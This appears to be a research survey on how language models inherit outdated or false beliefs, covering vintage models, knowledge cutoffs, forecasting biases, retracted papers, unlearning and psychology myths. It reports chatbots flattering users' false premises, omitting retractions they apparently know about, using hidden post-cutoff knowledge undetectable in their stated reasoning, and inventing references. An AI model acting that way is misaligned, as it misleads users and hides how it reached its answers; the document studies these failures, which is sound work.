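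Poor scans make the handicap worse. Software has to convert images of all pre-1931 pages into text, and in talkie's corpus it left "Dorothy" and "emerald" barely legible in a passage of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text converted this way learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on copies typed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer scanning software makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

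Models trained on old text also score lower on modern tests partly because the tests use modern language. Luo and colleagues rewrote part of a common-sense test in nineteenth-century prose, for example changing cookies to biscuits baked at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of a small modern model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, still 14 points ahead. Some of the vintage models' weakness comes from how people test them, but most of it seems to be real.

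In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that even a much stronger language model would fail Hassabis's test. He separates three kinds of reasoning: induction finds a general rule in many observations, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Zahavy grants that a modern model could plausibly do the deductions if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. But he thinks that language models lack any mechanism for abduction, and that induction couldn't have produced the assumptions because Einstein had so few observations.

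An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues gives this some support. As 张 recounts, they trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned to predict orbits without finding that law, and instead came up with a different, wrong law for each system.

Zahavy's claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of this kind of leap still looks too strong. He published it in January, and in May an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called that a genuine conceptual advance, though one that drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature. Many professional mistakes could also be corrected with much less than Einstein's leap. Recognizing the typhoid doctor's error required only that someone connect what bacteriologists knew about infection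 with the order in which he visited his patients. A vintage model that couldn't come up with relativity might still make that connection, and this would be a fairer test of whether imitation can get past a field's consensus.

### Where a current model's knowledge ends

Modern chatbots also have cutoffs, and the date a developer announces can be misleading. *Dated Data*, a 2024 paper by Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues, introduced the distinction between a model's stated cutoff and its effective cutoff, the date to which its knowledge of a subject extends. Luo and colleagues cite the paper as showing that the two differ even for modern models. TypewriterLM's stray volumes made its effective cutoff later than its stated one for a few topics. A chatbot's effective cutoff for the newest research is more likely to be earlier than its stated one, because people keep writing about a discovery for decades.

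Suppose a profession publishes 50 documents a year giving the same advice for 20 years, then reverses it, and every later document gives the new advice. If a model's training text ends six months after the reversal, it contains 1,000 documents with the old advice and 25 with the new, so the correction makes up about 2.4% of the total. The model's stated cutoff falls after the reversal, and its developers could truthfully say that the training text included the correction, but if the model follows frequency, as Krestnikov's networks did, it will give the old advice.

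Dates in the training text can reduce this problem. A model may learn that documents from the latest year recommend something new, and answer correctly when a question mentions that year. Developers can also give recent or authoritative sources more weight. But most people who ask a medical question don't mention a date, and the training data doesn't include guideline revisions made after the cutoff.

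The vintage models' training data may also contain less about the years just before their cutoffs. In Luo and colleagues' tests, surprisal began to rise shortly before each model's cutoff, although the training text should still have covered those years.

### Voicing a belief and holding it

Current models can also imitate the past without special training, and do so better than talkie. The hardest questions in *Chronologic* call for a passage or a line of dialogue from a particular setting. When models wrote their own answers to these questions, the conversational version of talkie scored 32.9 and GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4, on a scale where authentic passages average about 90. According to Underwood and colleagues, the imitations tend towards caricature. Characters in novels say "thee" and "thou" when they shouldn't, and women are too pious. Because current models are trained on text from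 later periods, hindsight may also influence their accounts of what people expected.

A modern model playing Charles Darwin will talk confidently about the ether. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, asked whether the model represents the ether as real while doing so. They used 15 characters, ten historical figures and five general types from past periods. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

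Their main instrument was a truth probe, a simple statistical classifier applied to a model's internal activity. They trained it on 800 true and 800 false statements and scaled its output so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also tested a model's commitment to a false belief by replying, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," after the model had asserted it. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the belief.

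Meta's Llama 3.3 70B learned each role from 300 in-character answers. It gave the character's identity in 98.4% of checks, but its belief in the period's false claims rose by only 0.05 on the probe's scale. When challenged, it defended 14.2% of those false claims, compared with 64.9% of the claims that were accepted then and are still true today, so it was not simply giving way to the mention of experts. It often took back a false claim while staying in character.

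More intensive training narrowed the gap between role-playing a belief and holding it. In Open Character Training, developers write a short description of a character's voice and worldview, train the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then train it further on the character's reflections about itself. After this training, Llama defended 62.3% of the period's false beliefs and reasoned from them 70.1% of the time. It also denied modern truths much more often than before. The probe score still rose by only 0.124, and the behavioural effects were weaker in a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B.

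Yudkowsky's actress can perform a mistake without being prone to it. A language model can do something similar, at least when its training text contains both the mistake and the correction. Apart from leaks of later text, Talkie's training text contained no corrections of errors discovered after 1930. When Talkie repeats one of these errors, it may have no more accurate answer available.

A truth probe also would not easily reveal whether a current model treats as false a mistaken claim that experts still accept. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than to whether the model treats it as true. This makes little difference for the ether, since today's experts reject it and most of their writing reflects that. For a false claim that experts still accept, a high score could mean that the model treats the claim as true,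 or only that the claim resembles many others in the training text.

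## Forecasters' errors and hindsight in model answers

Forecasters leave a dated record of what they believed, and events later show where they were wrong. If their mistakes follow a pattern, researchers can check whether a language model makes the same ones. *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (Bybee, 2023) was an early attempt to do this with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

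### Expectations from old headlines

Bybee sampled 300 *Wall Street Journal* articles from each month between 1984 and 2021. For each headline, Bybee asked GPT-3.5 whether the news would raise or lower the S&P 500 share index and 13 economic series, such as consumer prices and housing starts. For each quarter, Bybee then subtracted the share of "decrease" answers from the share of "increase" answers, leaving out the uncertain ones. A quarter with 60 "increase" answers and 40 "decrease" answers would score 0.2.

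The stock market scores correlated at 0.59 with the expectations of chief financial officers (CFOs) in a Duke University survey, and at 0.35 with those of individual investors. Surveys of investors have a similar average correlation with one another, at 0.43.

The model also reproduced the investors' mistake of extrapolation, which is expecting recent returns to continue. Suppose shares return 7% a year on average and have just risen 25%. An extrapolating investor might now expect 12%, although the shares now cost more for the same dividends, which makes a return below 7% more likely. GPT-3.5's scores tended to be higher after good years, and high scores tended to precede low returns. Both patterns also appeared in the investors' survey answers.

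Bybee's other example is under-reaction. Suppose professional forecasters expect 2% inflation, news arrives that justifies a forecast of 4%, and they raise theirs only to 3%. If inflation turns out to be 4%, they moved in the right direction but not far enough. Economists look for this pattern with the equation

actual − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

A positive b means under-reaction, because outcomes tend to be higher than forecasts that were revised upward. If the forecasters had jumped to 5% instead, the outcome minus the forecast would be −1 and the revision would be +3, which indicates over-reaction.

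Bybee replaced the revisions with the model's scores and took the errors from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American survey. Across 11 series, the scores had a correlation of 0.14 with the professionals' errors, close to the 0.12 for the professionals' own revisions. Bybee concludes that the model shares their under-reaction. But the test uses only the professionals' errors, and GPT-3.5 gave only directions, so it had no inflation forecast of its own that could be too low. The result would look the same if the model had read the news correctly and the professionals had under-reacted to it. The evidence for extrapolation is more direct, because there the model's own scores were in the wrong direction.

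Memory probably doesn't explain the agreement. The correlation with individual investors was 0.46 on articles from after GPT-3.5's knowledge cutoff. The economic scores also matched the professionals' revisions much more closely than they matched later outcomes. One would expect the reverse if the model were recalling outcomes.

When test data are artificial, models cannot have memorized the outcomes. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), GPT models played managers forecasting demand over 50 rounds. In a stable market, demand varied randomly around a fixed average, so the best forecaster would ignore the latest figure. In an unstable market, the average kept moving, and the best forecaster would move its forecast 94% of the way to the latest figure. GPT-4 moved 16% of the way in the stable market and 33% in the unstable one. If it had forecast 100 and demand was 120, its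 next forecast would be about 103 in the stable market, where 100 was best, and about 107 in the unstable market, where 119 was best.

Psychologists had predicted that people would make both errors. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), a newer model, Qwen3-32B, reproduced a related human pattern by over-reacting most when shocks faded quickly. The resemblance alone doesn't show that the models learned the habit from people's writing, because any forecaster who always revises by a moderate amount will over-react in stable markets and under-react in unstable ones.

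### Playing executives and central bank forecasters

*CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) compared GPT-5.4's answers with 6,075 answers that CFOs of public companies gave to the Duke survey between 2002 and 2025. For each answer, the prompt told the model to play that executive on the survey date, use only information available then, and rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. The prompt also described the company and included up to 12 of the executive's earlier answers. Duke doesn't publish individual answers, so the model could not have memorised them.

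The model's ratings explained 27% of the variation in the executives' answers. That share rose from 10% for executives with no earlier answers to 49% for those with more than three. Without earlier answers, the model gave nearly the same rating to every executive in the same quarter, with about one-fourth of the spread found among the real executives.

The model and the executives made their clearest shared mistake in early 2020. Covid-19 was weeks away from shutting down much of the economy, but the executives were no less optimistic than in the preceding quarters, and neither was the model, which had an information cutoff of February 14. Graham and colleagues take this as an informal sign that the model didn't use information from after the cutoff. But the prompt also included many of the executives' earlier optimistic answers, with an instruction to treat them as a strong guide. The model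 may have misjudged the situation as the executives did, or it may have mostly projected their past answers forward. The study can't show which, because it compares the model's answers with the executives' answers and not with what happened in the economy.

Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, compared forecasts with outcomes. They collected 2,368 short descriptions of economic experts and had GPT-4o play each expert in 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, from 2013 to 2025. Each persona predicted inflation, core inflation (which excludes food and energy), growth and unemployment in the euro area.

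The median persona and the median human were wrong by similar amounts. In the rounds up to 2023, their forecasts of the next year's inflation missed by an average of 0.95 and 1.00 percentage points, respectively. Two years ahead, they missed by 1.02 and 1.03. The average errors were identical in about half of the 16 comparisons, and the two medians often matched in individual rounds. The largest gap was for growth two years ahead, with errors of 0.60 and 0.90.

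Much of this agreement may come from the prompt, which gave the model the human panel's median forecasts from the previous round. The January 2013 prompt listed expected inflation of 1.8% for 2014 and 1.9% for 2015, but actual inflation was about 0.4% and close to zero, respectively. A model that stayed near the listed figures would have repeated the panel's error even if it had learned nothing about forecasters in training. Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, ran a similar exercise on the American survey and found that removing past human forecasts from the prompt made the model's accuracy "degrade drastically". These two studies therefore show how a model uses experts' forecasts when given them, while Bybee's headlines are better evidence of what a model learned in training.

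The 2,368 expert personas barely disagreed with one another. Their forecasts of the next year's inflation had a typical standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.24 among the humans, and leaving out the persona descriptions made no measurable difference to accuracy. Averaging the personas' forecasts does little to cancel errors, because they answered almost like a single forecaster.

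### Lookahead bias

A model can't be fairly tested on whether it would have foreseen an event if its training text reports the outcome. Economists call this problem lookahead bias. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of Kodak, whose shares tripled in July 2020 after news of a loan to make drug ingredients. A model's training text may contain both the announcement and reports of the price jump, so a correct "prediction" from the headline may only be recall.

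The obvious remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tried this with nine models and 477 forecasting questions, telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. They scored each answer as

Brier score = (p − y)²

where p is the probability the model gave to an event and y is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25.

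If the instruction had fully worked, the models would have done no better on events their training text covered than on events after their cutoffs, but it closed only 48% of the gap. The models almost never mentioned anything after 2022 in their written reasoning, so a reader would have missed the leak. Li and colleagues also checked that the later questions weren't simply harder. On questions about late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September, scored 0.204. On questions that neither model could have read about, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21.

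The date given in a prompt can bring hindsight into a model's forecasts. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models identical economic statistics with either a real or a false current date, and told them to ignore later knowledge. A model following the instruction should produce the same forecasts either way, and none of those tested did. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) put false historical dates on real monthly data, for example by dating figures from another period to the 2008 financial crisis. The models' pessimism tended to follow the false dates. Claude Haiku 4.5 made pessimistic predictions more often in crisis months than in calm ones, and this gap was 49.5 percentage points wider when Jia sorted the months by their false dates than by their true ones. All six models from the 2026 generation showed the effect.

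These results make it harder to rely on the cutoff in the CFO study. The study's model could also search the web, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) warns that an innocent query about a company's share price can return an article that reveals the outcome. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out indirect contamination.

Lookahead bias usually makes a model look wiser than the people it learned from. If a model "predicts" the 2008 crisis after training on text about it, that is not evidence that it would have avoided the mistakes of 2007. An error it shares with the forecasters of 2007 is more informative, because knowledge of the outcome should have moved its answer away from theirs. Training only on earlier text avoids the problem. Vintage models are trained this way, and *DatedGPT* (2026) applies the same method to recent years, but such models are much smaller than the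 leading ones.

### What commentators write before and after

Hindsight bias is already in the text that models learn from. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether models can find biased passages in news, defines it as presenting a known outcome as if it had been obvious beforehand. An article from 2010 might say that anyone paying attention could have seen the financial crisis coming. A model trained on many such articles picks up the view that the warnings were clear in 2007, although most forecasters missed them at the time.

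Commentary written before an event has a different fault, overconfidence. *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on his long study of political forecasting, reported that experts in demand with the media were more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues. When they called something 80% likely, it happened well under 80% of the time. Someone with one big idea and a firm prediction makes a better interview than someone who lists reasons for doubt. Editors have little reason to check predictions years later, and experts whose predictions failed often told Tetlock that they had been almost right or merely early. A model trained to predict published commentary therefore learns from text that expresses more certainty than the experts' records justify.

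### Rival theories without their names

Hindsight can also look like scientific judgment. A chatbot's preference for Einstein's relativity over the ether may come from weighing the arguments, or only from text written after relativity won. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a small experiment that tried to tell the two apart. It gave an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters two rival accounts of the same evidence and asked it to pick the one that reinterpreted that evidence.

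Three of the five episodes were real, and the researchers invented the other two as controls. In one real episode, from 1998, distant supernovae looked fainter than expected, either because the universe's expansion is accelerating or because grey dust dims their light. In another, Einstein's relativity competed with Hendrik Lorentz's theory, which kept the ether. In the third, from 1984, Dan Shechtman and colleagues reported a metal with a symmetry that crystals supposedly couldn't have, a result that the chemist Linus Pauling explained as ordinary crystals growing together.

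Each condition presented every episode to the model 12 times, with the order of the two theories shuffled. The first condition used the real names. The second replaced them with arbitrary labels but kept the statistics on how well each theory fitted the data. The third removed the statistics as well. Guessing would score 50%.

| Episode | Names shown | Names removed | Names and statistics removed |
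|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating expansion or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or the ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New kind of crystal or ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Relativity stayed recognisable because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) appears throughout the theory and remains identifiable with another letter in place of v. This one episode also raises the averages. Without it, the model picked correctly in only 17 of 48 attempts (35%) when the names were missing but the statistics remained, which is worse than guessing.

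The paper concludes that on these episodes the model behaved as though it was recalling history rather than judging the theories. The crystal dispute fits that conclusion well, since removing the names took the model from a perfect score to chance. The drop from 83% to 25% on the invented episodes is hard to explain this way, because they had no history to recall. Perhaps the names in those episodes described what the quantities were, so removing them also took away information the model needed to judge the theories. The 25% score also suggests that something drew the model towards the wrong theory, since guessing would get about half right.

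Five episodes are too few to determine which explanation is correct. The 60 answers in each condition are repeated answers to the same five questions, so they show how consistently the model answers those questions but little about how it would do on a sixth. The paper's claims are limited to these five episodes.

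## Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a retraction notice and usually adds the word "retracted" to the paper's title on its website. The correction is often on the same page as the claim, so retractions are a good test of whether a written correction reaches a model. Findings that other researchers couldn't reproduce, but that no journal retracted, have no such notice.

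A retraction doesn't always mean that the finding is wrong. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, list five main causes: plagiarism, duplicate publication, ethical violations, misconduct and honest mistakes. Only misconduct and mistakes give readers much reason to doubt the result. Researchers keep citing papers after they are retracted, though less often, and most of those citations are positive. For a much-cited paper, the documents that repeat the claim probably outnumber those that report the retraction, so a model that reproduces the more common statement would repeat the claim.

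### Reviews that never mentioned the problem

Thelwall and colleagues chose papers whose problems were likely to have been discussed in a model's training data. From 56,705 retracted or questioned papers, they selected those with the most attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, then removed any without usable abstracts, which left 217. Journals had retracted most of these and corrected, replaced or published warnings about most of the rest. In September 2024, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the title and abstract of each paper and asked it to grade the research from one to four stars on the scale used in Britain's national research assessment. They repeated the request 30 times per paper.

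None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. The average grade was between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading") for 73% of the papers. The model mostly criticised the 27 lowest-scoring papers for being weak or unoriginal, and in five cases it called the topic controversial. The model's knowledge cutoff explains little of this, because only eight of the 217 papers drew their first serious criticism after that date.

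Two other entries accidentally contained a retraction notice in place of the abstract, and the model gave them average grades of 1.01 and 1.13. It may have graded them low because the prompt showed that the papers had been retracted, or just because a retraction notice describes no research.

In a second test, Thelwall and colleagues took 61 claims from the retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked the model ten times whether each was true. They left out papers that journals had retracted only for duplication or ethical violations. About 66% of the answers called the claim true, partly true or consistent with research, and about 1% called it false. The 66% is not an error rate, because a retracted claim can still be true. The study also had no comparison group of claims from sound papers. One claim the model endorsed was certainly false: that the earliest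 known cheetah was *Acinonyx kurteni*, a species known only from a forged fossil. The journal had retracted that paper in 2012.

The model's answers expressed doubt every time about only five claims, three of which concerned Covid-19 and ivermectin, face masks or vaccination. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that its training data covered these subjects extensively or that it had been trained to be especially cautious about them. Many people had argued against such claims at length, but very few write about subjects such as prehistoric cheetahs.

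### Asking outright

A model that doesn't mention a retraction in a review may still identify the paper as retracted when asked. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, therefore asked three open models directly about 161 of the same papers, all retracted before October 2023. Anyone can download these models and run them without an internet connection. Their training text extended at least nine months past the last retraction.

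OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B recognised 29 of the 161 papers as retracted (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%). Thelwall also tested the models on 34,070 unretracted papers from the publisher MDPI. The models wrongly reported a retraction in only about 0.1% of the usable answers, so they weren't finding the retracted papers by guessing.

They also tended to recognise the same ones. If each model had recognised papers independently of the others, the expected number recognised by all three would have been

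161 × 0.180 × 0.155 × 0.118 ≈ 0.5

The actual number was 14, probably because the three companies trained their models on much of the same text, so a retraction with enough coverage to register in one model often registered in the others. All three models also missed the same 125 papers, compared with about 98 if the models had been independent, so asking a second model is a weaker check than it seems.

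Even when a model correctly reported a retraction, the details were usually wrong. Gemma attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to fabricated data and results that others couldn't reproduce. The journal's notice described problems with the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing. The model seems to have learned that something was wrong with the paper and filled in a typical reason.

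Many of the wrong answers cited the lack of any sign of retraction in the supplied text. The models had apparently searched the title and abstract for a label instead of using what they had learned in training. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it told them to answer the question about the article "from its title and abstract". A model that followed this literally would have ignored anything it had learned about the article in training, so the 12–18% may understate what the models had learned. The models usually found a label when there was one. The MDPI collection inadvertently included three retracted papers with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and when the models received the full text, eight of the nine answers reported the retraction.

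A model might also judge from a paper's content that it deserved retraction. Thelwall asked the same models whether the MDPI papers contained clear errors of method. Gemma reported such errors in at least 97% of each journal's papers, and GPT-OSS in 58–95%, depending on the journal. Because the models reported errors in most papers, their answers can't identify the few that a journal should retract.

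The low false-alarm rate may not hold for papers by authors who have had other work retracted. Konradin Metze and colleagues tested this in 2025 with papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, they gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers: 50 of Boldt's retracted papers, 50 of his papers that had not been retracted, and 32 by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly described almost 18% of Boldt's other papers and about 4.5% of his namesakes' papers as retracted. When the researchers questioned seven of the chatbots again three months later, some answers had changed to vague warnings that a paper was "worth double-checking".

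### Where the correction gets lost

A model can fail to warn a user about a retracted claim because it never learned of the retraction, doesn't connect the retraction with the claim, or makes the connection but leaves it out of the answer. New text or a web search can supply a missing fact, while a better prompt might be enough to bring out something the model has already learned.

Some models' training text lacks some retractions, most obviously those issued after the training cutoff. Thelwall doubts that this explains much about how models treat famous retracted papers, since news of those retractions probably appeared in the training text many times.

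A missing connection seems more likely for many of them. Thelwall suggests that models may store what they have read about a retraction in a form that a title and abstract seldom bring up. The wording of retraction notices probably doesn't help. The superconductivity notice concerned materials and measurements, and it didn't say that the substance fails to superconduct. A model could learn to predict every word of such a notice without lowering the probability it gives the original claim, because a retraction withdraws support for a claim but doesn't usually say the claim is false. To apply the correction, the model would have to infer that a claim is doubtful once its main evidence is gone. The chatbots Metze tested did seem to make a connection, but partly with the author's name instead of the particular paper.

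Evidence on the last failure, leaving the retraction out, comes from Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*. They took the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked chatbots which study had reached each one. GPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and warned of the retraction in just over 60% of those, each time explaining the reason. Grok 3 used retracted papers in 69 answers and gave a warning in 32. In the remaining answers, the chatbots had found the paper behind the claim and still presented it without a warning. Some of those may be cases where the chatbot knew and didn't say so, but it may equally not have known. (DeepSeek-V3 had a more basic problem, inventing references in 82 of its 93 answers.)

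Separating a failure to recognize a retraction from a failure to mention it would require asking one model about the same paper in several ways. Thelwall's two studies come close. The reviews never mentioned retractions, while recognition was 12–18% when he asked directly. But the studies used different models, so the comparison is only weak evidence that models can recognize some retractions they don't mention.

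### Tools that can look things up

A chatbot with a search tool could check whether a paper has been retracted. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. They used 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and five of the most recently retracted. For each paper, they asked the tools for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why.

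ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. The other general-purpose chatbots did so for between four and seven. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which their makers sell as research tools, did so for none. Each tool's answers to the first two questions mentioned between two and eight of the retracted papers without a warning, when a user would have had no particular reason to check. A tool that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning its retraction got no credit.

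Labenbacher and colleagues think the specialist tools did worse because several of them rely on fixed databases that their makers don't regularly update with retraction notices. An *MIT Technology Review* article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, supports this explanation. In June 2025 the magazine asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without noting the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data to its search engine, and in August it cited only five, according to the article as quoted by the blog beSpacific.

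More thorough searching may also help. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Aaron Tay describes testing eight tools on a retracted paper about mentoring in science. The "Deep Research" modes of OpenAI, Gemini and Perplexity, which carry out many searches before they answer, flagged the retraction, while SciSpace, Undermind and two other academic tools did not. The test covered only one paper, and its retraction was well publicised. Tay also points out that users can upload a retracted paper themselves, a problem that search alone doesn't solve. A copy saved before the retraction contains no notice.

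Chauhan (2026) points out in *Dead Science Walking* that a system can't discount retracted evidence if the text it is given doesn't mention the retraction. The improvement at Consensus suggests that supplying retraction data fixes much of the problem. Most of these tests used tools from mid-2025, and current chatbots may well do better when they search.

### Trying to remove a claim

Developers could also try to delete a retracted claim from the model through unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose particular information while keeping everything else. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) introduces a test of unlearning called SciUnlearn, which includes 141 claims from 91 retracted papers in Dolma, a public collection of training text.

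For each claim, GPT-5 wrote up to eight questions, including multiple-choice, true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank ones. Paul and colleagues kept the questions that the open model OLMo 3 7B could already answer and split them into two sets that asked about the same claims in different words. They trained the model to forget the answers to one set and tested it on both. If the training had removed the claims themselves, scores should have fallen about equally on the two sets.

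One of their methods, Gradient Difference, is partly pretraining in reverse. It updates the model's parameters θ at each step as follows:

θ_new = θ − η w_r ∇L_retain + η w_f ∇L_forget

L_retain is the usual prediction penalty on answers the model should keep, and L_forget is the penalty on answers it should forget. ∇ gives the direction in which changing the parameters increases a penalty fastest, η sets the step size, and the weights w_r and w_f balance the two aims. The minus sign makes the model better at the answers it should keep, and the plus sign makes it worse at the ones it should forget.

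The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the expected one, before and after unlearning. The last column is the score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Negative preference optimization (NPO), another method, trains the model to give the unwanted answers less probability than the original model did. Paul and colleagues combined it here with training on answers the model should keep.

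| Model and method | Set used for unlearning | Questions in that set | Other wordings | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, Gradient Difference | First | 87.9% → 44.6% | 84.6% → 78.5% | 58.8% → 58.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B, Gradient Difference | Second | 84.6% → 44.1% | 87.9% → 54.9% | 58.8% → 56.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Gradient Difference | First | 84.6% → 67.9% | 76.2% → 75.4% | 64.8% → 64.7% |
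| Llama 3 8B, NPO | First | 84.6% → 33.1% | 76.2% → 12.8% | 64.8% → 51.1% |

In the first row, OLMo lost about half of its correct answers to the questions used for unlearning, but few of those to other wordings of the same claims. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress particular phrasings. The second row fits that conclusion less well, because unlearning the second set also caused a large drop on the first. NPO reduced Llama's scores on both sets, but it also damaged the model's general knowledge.

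These results suggest that a model's ability to answer different wordings depends on partly separate associations, and that training can disrupt some of them while leaving others intact. If the model stored a claim as a single record, deleting the record would affect every question about it. Unlearning may not even erase the answers the model gets wrong. In a parallel test on computer science papers, unlearning the first set with Gradient Difference made OLMo get 67% of that set's true-or-false questions wrong and none of those in the other set. If unlearning had erased the claims, OLMo would have answered at chance and got about half of each set wrong. It seems to have learned to give the opposite answer to particular questions.

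Widely cited claims may also be harder to remove from a model. In most of the comparisons on the computer science papers, the papers for which forgetting spread to the other wordings had fewer citations than the rest. Paul and colleagues attribute this to other papers restating a widely cited claim in many ways, which leaves many traces of it in the model. If they are right, claims from the most influential retracted papers would be the hardest to remove. However, the evidence comes from small models, and citation counts only roughly measure how often a claim appears in the training text.

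Successful unlearning would remove the claim from the model without teaching it that the paper was retracted. Someone who has read about a retracted study and asks a chatbot about it needs to know that the journal withdrew it. Labenbacher and colleagues similarly argue that general-purpose chatbots should be able to discuss retracted papers as long as they clearly state the papers' status. They consider it more realistic to check the sources of a finished answer against retraction records than to change the model.

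## Psychology findings that failed to replicate

A replication retests a published claim using new or existing data that the original researchers didn't use. In the early 2010s the psychologist Brian Nosek and colleagues repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original results only 39% of the time, as The New York Times (2026) recounts. Results like this became known as the replication crisis. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, retested claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. By the usual test of statistical significance, 49% of the papers replicated, both overall and among the 58 psychology papers. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A failed replication doesn't prove a claim false, since the second study may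 have missed a real effect or changed something that affected the result.

Unlike most retracted papers, a paper that failed to replicate carries no notice. The failure appears in a separate article, if a journal will publish one. When the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell submitted a failed replication of an AI paper, a journal rejected it for lack of novelty. Journals also favour positive results. About 90% of the 3,066 claims that Tyner and colleagues found in a sample of 200 papers were statistically significant. The papers they tested were 8 to 17 years old when the replication results came out, long enough for textbooks and popular books to repeat a striking finding. A model's training text therefore probably contains many more passages stating a famous finding than questioning it.

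Researchers have tested language models on such findings by asking three different questions:

- Does the model say that a discredited claim is true?
- Does the effect appear when the model plays the participant?
- Can the model predict which claims will replicate?

A model that can correctly report a failed replication may still act as if the original finding were true. Take ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. A model might correctly report that large replications found little sign of it, yet give up early on a puzzle when playing a tired participant, because tired people in stories often do.

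### Asking whether a myth is true

*Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior* (Richter, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025) tested three chatbots on 20 neuromyths, which are false beliefs about the brain and learning. The best known is that students learn more when teaching matches their preferred "learning style", such as visual or auditory. In an earlier survey, 93% of British teachers and 96% of Dutch teachers agreed with it.

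The researchers presented each myth to each chatbot in four ways, 14 times each. One was a direct question about whether the myth was true. Another was a practical request based on the myth, such as a teacher asking for resources "for my visual learners". The other two were the same request with an added instruction. The table shows how often the chatbots endorsed the myth or failed to point it out.

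| Form of the question | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 27% | 26% | 26% |
| Practical request | 65% | 66% | 51% |
| Practical request, asking for scientific evidence | 56% | 64% | 36% |
| Practical request, asking for correction of unsupported assumptions | 24% | 21% | 14% |

The chatbots did better on the direct questions than teachers in earlier studies, who typically got 40–60% wrong. But when a teacher asked for help with a lesson, the chatbots left out most of what they had learned about the myths. The studies of retracted papers couldn't clearly distinguish models that hadn't learned of a problem from models that left it out of their answers. This study gave the same models the same myths in several forms, and the last row shows that they could identify most of the myths.

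Richter and colleagues blame sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user's premise, which later training can encourage. Imitation of training text might also explain it. When a web page opens with a request for visual learning materials, the rest is probably a list of them, and a model that learned from such pages would continue the same way. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

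The study may also overstate how well the instruction to correct unsupported assumptions works. Every practical request in it contained a misconception, so a chatbot that objected to everything would have scored perfectly. The study did not measure how often the instruction made chatbots object when a teacher was right.

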